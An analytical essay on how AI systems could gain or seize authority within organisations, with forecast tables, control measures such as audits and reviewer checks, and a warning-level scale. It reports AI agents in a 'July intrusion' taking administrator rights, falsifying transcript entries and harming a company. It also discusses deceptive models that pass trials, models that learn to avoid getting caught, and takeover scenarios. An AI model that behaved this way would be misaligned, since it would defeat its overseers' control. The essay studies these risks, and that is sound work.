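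Some organisations have already withdrawn or paused AI systems. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a self-driving car company, the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems, and OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days. These cases are only partial evidence against Sabien's argument, because passengers had other cars, the Pentagon had other suppliers and OpenAI had older models. Sabien himself notes that AI makes it cheaper to switch from one software system to another. This makes it easier to abandon a bad model, but usually for another AI that might share its faults, and returning the work to people would be much harder.

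*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related loss of control that doesn't require an AI with a plan. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this argument assumes institutions now serve people well enough for people to correct them. If the paper overestimates this, the essay argues, the rest of its framework needs re-examining.

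The essay also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo. According to the paper, people delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are, so their own abilities decline and they become less and less able to resist. Some OpenAI researchers have stopped going to their colleagues for technical help, which might be a weak, early sign of declining ability.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a state of vulnerability in which an advanced AI would need only a trigger to cause a loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. GPT-2 and GPT-3, for example, malfunctioned by giving bizarre answers to a rare string of text.

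Stix and colleagues think tight permissions can reduce the risk only until economic and strategic pressure loosens them. After that, they think a loss of control will eventually follow unless society contains the danger with monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans.

They don't say when, and their conclusion depends on how the risk changes. If the chance of a catastrophic malfunction stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63 percent. If it started at 1 percent and better safeguards halved it every year, the chance of ever having one would stay below about 2 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody knows which pattern AI would follow. Stix and colleagues expect the risk to change with every new model, tool or permission, which makes a steady decline harder to count on.

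### Why the gap might last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. AI methods can improve suddenly, but companies then have to build products, reorganise work around them and learn where they fail. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it.

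Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

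According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a later paper they co-wrote also addresses reliability, proposing to measure it separately from an agent's accuracy because it has lagged behind. An agent that picks the right repair 95 times in 100 is a useful adviser, but an operator needs to know what happens in the other five cases before letting it act alone.

Legal responsibility is another reason why Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits to last. Companies in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation raced to cut safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. In self-driving cars, Waymo has been the most cautious and has done best, while Cruise fell behind and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media went differently because it is hard to prove that a company's feed caused a particular harm. AI agents could follow either pattern. It is easy to identify the victim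 when an agent deletes a customer's database, but there may be no proof of harm when an agent slants its advice to a minister.

Sabien, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the reviewer starts approving actions without real scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. They disagree about what can replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor list least privilege, audits, circuit breakers, reversible actions and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones. People already run nuclear reactors in a similar way, with narrow automation for the fastest tasks and human control of the whole. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, how much authority an AI gets remains a policy choice. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

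They also expect an AI to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with more. Telecom operators do this when they move one scenario at a time to Level 4. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it had enough authority would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle with testing, study of the model's internals and help from other AI. The July intrusion partly supports each side. The agents broke the rules early, when people could still stop them, but OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a warning.

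### Replies from each side

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to choose a sepsis tool, but a study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. This is good evidence of fast adoption but weak evidence that doctors are granting AI authority, because they still write the prescriptions.

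The reply is stronger on whose adoption matters. In *AI 2027*, the important users are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own products and can put a new model to work immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and most of their evidence comes from hospitals, courts and cars. So the two sides are partly describing different sectors. The operators' plans fit this reading, since grid operators mostly use AI for advice while AI companies already let agents act alone.

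They also disagree about how AI will improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that growth would be continuous but replies that it can still be extremely fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology.

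Slow adoption does not protect against an intruder. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same applies to an AI that breaks in by itself. They think keeping advanced AI out of the wrong hands would be costly and hard to enforce, so they want governments to spread defences across society instead. They warn that governments that neglect these defences may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

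### Dates for capability and dates for authority

Forecasters differ by decades on when AI will match people in general. Metaculus (July 2026), a website where people forecast events, gave August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and, in a separate question, October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047.

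Part of the difference comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The table lists these forecasts alongside the operators' targets and the scenarios' dates. It labels *AI 2027* as fiction because its dated events are part of a story, although its writers also make forecasts.

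| Date | Event | Source | Kind | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, now past | U3 seizes its developer's data centres | Clymer's story | Fiction | Authority, taken |
| 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, unless someone slows progress | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Forecast | Capability |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 handles its developer's security | *AI 2027* | Fiction | Authority, granted |
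| 2027–2035 | AI begins to improve itself in a loop | AI Futures Project, 2025 | Forecast | Capability |
| March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Target | Capability |
| April 2028 | Agents in half of federal operations and services | UAE government | Target | Authority, granted |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy | *AI 2027* | Fiction | Authority, mostly granted |
| August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | Forecast | Capability |
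| 2030 | Level 4 in some operations, for 85 percent of operators surveyed | TM Forum | Target | Authority, granted |
| October 2032 | First general AI system | Metaculus | Forecast | Capability |
| 2047 or 2050 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecast | Capability |
| Over decades | AI transforms the economy | Narayanan and Kapoor | Forecast | Adoption |

Outside fiction, only the UAE and the telecom operators give dates for granting AI authority, and both plan to grant only bounded authority. None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for an AI with fleet-wide control of an organisation.

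A date for general AI can't be used as the date when operators will grant AI the authority these scenarios assume. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they often define a milestone by tests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exams in maths, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040. A model could pass those exams without having an account on any company's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of capability will lead to sudden effects on the world.

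How long authority lags behind capability depends on the organisation. An AI company can use its new model at once, while a utility may wait years for equipment, training and approval. Authority can also come before capability. CrowdStrike's update channel could stop millions of computers even though it had no intelligence, and an Azure customer could let today's agent change permissions by adjusting a few settings.

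A capability date is more informative about seizure than about granted authority, because an AI that can break in doesn't need anyone's approval. The date still depends on the defences. The July agents gained administrator rights in parts of two companies' systems long before most of the dates in the table.

### Signs of wider grants

Officials and managers could openly decide to grant agents as much authority as the scenarios assume. The clearest sign would be an operator letting an agent change its own permissions. AWS currently forbids its operations agent from changing the boundaries that limit it, so customers would probably notice if AWS relaxed that rule. On Azure, the equivalent sign would be many customers combining Autonomous mode with the right to assign roles.

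Other signs depend on the sector. A telecom operator might let AI handle upgrades and reconfiguration, now among the least automated jobs. The UAE might relax its ban on agents deciding matters that affect people's livelihoods. The Pentagon might put drones from every service under one program, or an AI company might put a model in charge of the company's security. Apart from military and internal company decisions, most of these changes would appear in product documentation, contracts or official announcements, so outsiders could follow this route more easily than the others.

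### Signs of accumulation

Authority can also build up without any such decision. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a possible result, a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems before anything goes wrong. People understand less and less of this work, so they judge AI by its results and find it harder to step in when something goes badly.

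In 2023, Christiano thought people would probably be all right even if every deep-learning system turned against them at once. He expects this to change even if the future goes well. In his optimistic scenario, people don't let AI become powerful enough to overcome them until they have good reason to believe it won't.

An operator can check its own records for signs that an AI agent has accumulated authority. It could count the exceptions to its permission rules and check how old they are, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest for AI companies. It could also track how long reviewers take over each approval. If reviewers reject fewer proposals, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. To tell which, the operator could occasionally send them a proposal that it knows to be harmful. A utility could also run its control room without AI for a day to see whether the staff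 can still cope.

Few organisations publish figures like these, so outsiders would probably be the last to notice authority accumulating. Anthropic is an exception, reporting that about 50 flagged cases a week reach a person. If that number stayed the same while the number of agents grew tenfold, people would oversee a much smaller share of the work.

### Signs of seizure

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale for the most alarming AI behaviour, with five warning levels above a normal Level 0. The institute, an American think tank, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The paper lists seven behaviours to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as elevated permissions.

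| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours |
| 1 | Behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
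| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm at scale |

The July intrusion is hard to place on the scale, which works poorly when a test doesn't stay contained. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents took administrator rights, falsified some transcript entries and harmed a real company, which is closer to Level 4. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so Level 3 is probably the fairest reading for late 2026. Level 5 would be wrong because staff stopped the agents.

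The warning levels suit seizure much better than the other two routes, because they measure what an AI does without permission. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gets most of its authority from officials who grant it willingly, and its deception goes unnoticed. Its observed behavior might put it at a low level until it controlled the army. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, so anyone using its levels would need to track grants of authority as well as incidents.

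The most serious signs of seizure would be copies of a model running outside its developer's control, or access that survives after staff think they have removed it. A limited form of the second sign appeared in July, when a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind. Another sign would be a mismatch between a company's logs and a separate record that its AI can't reach.

A fall in reported incidents would be harder to interpret. Christiano says that when developers penalise a model for small offences, it may learn either to behave well or to avoid getting caught. Developers could find out more about which it has learned by checking the model in ways it doesn't expect.
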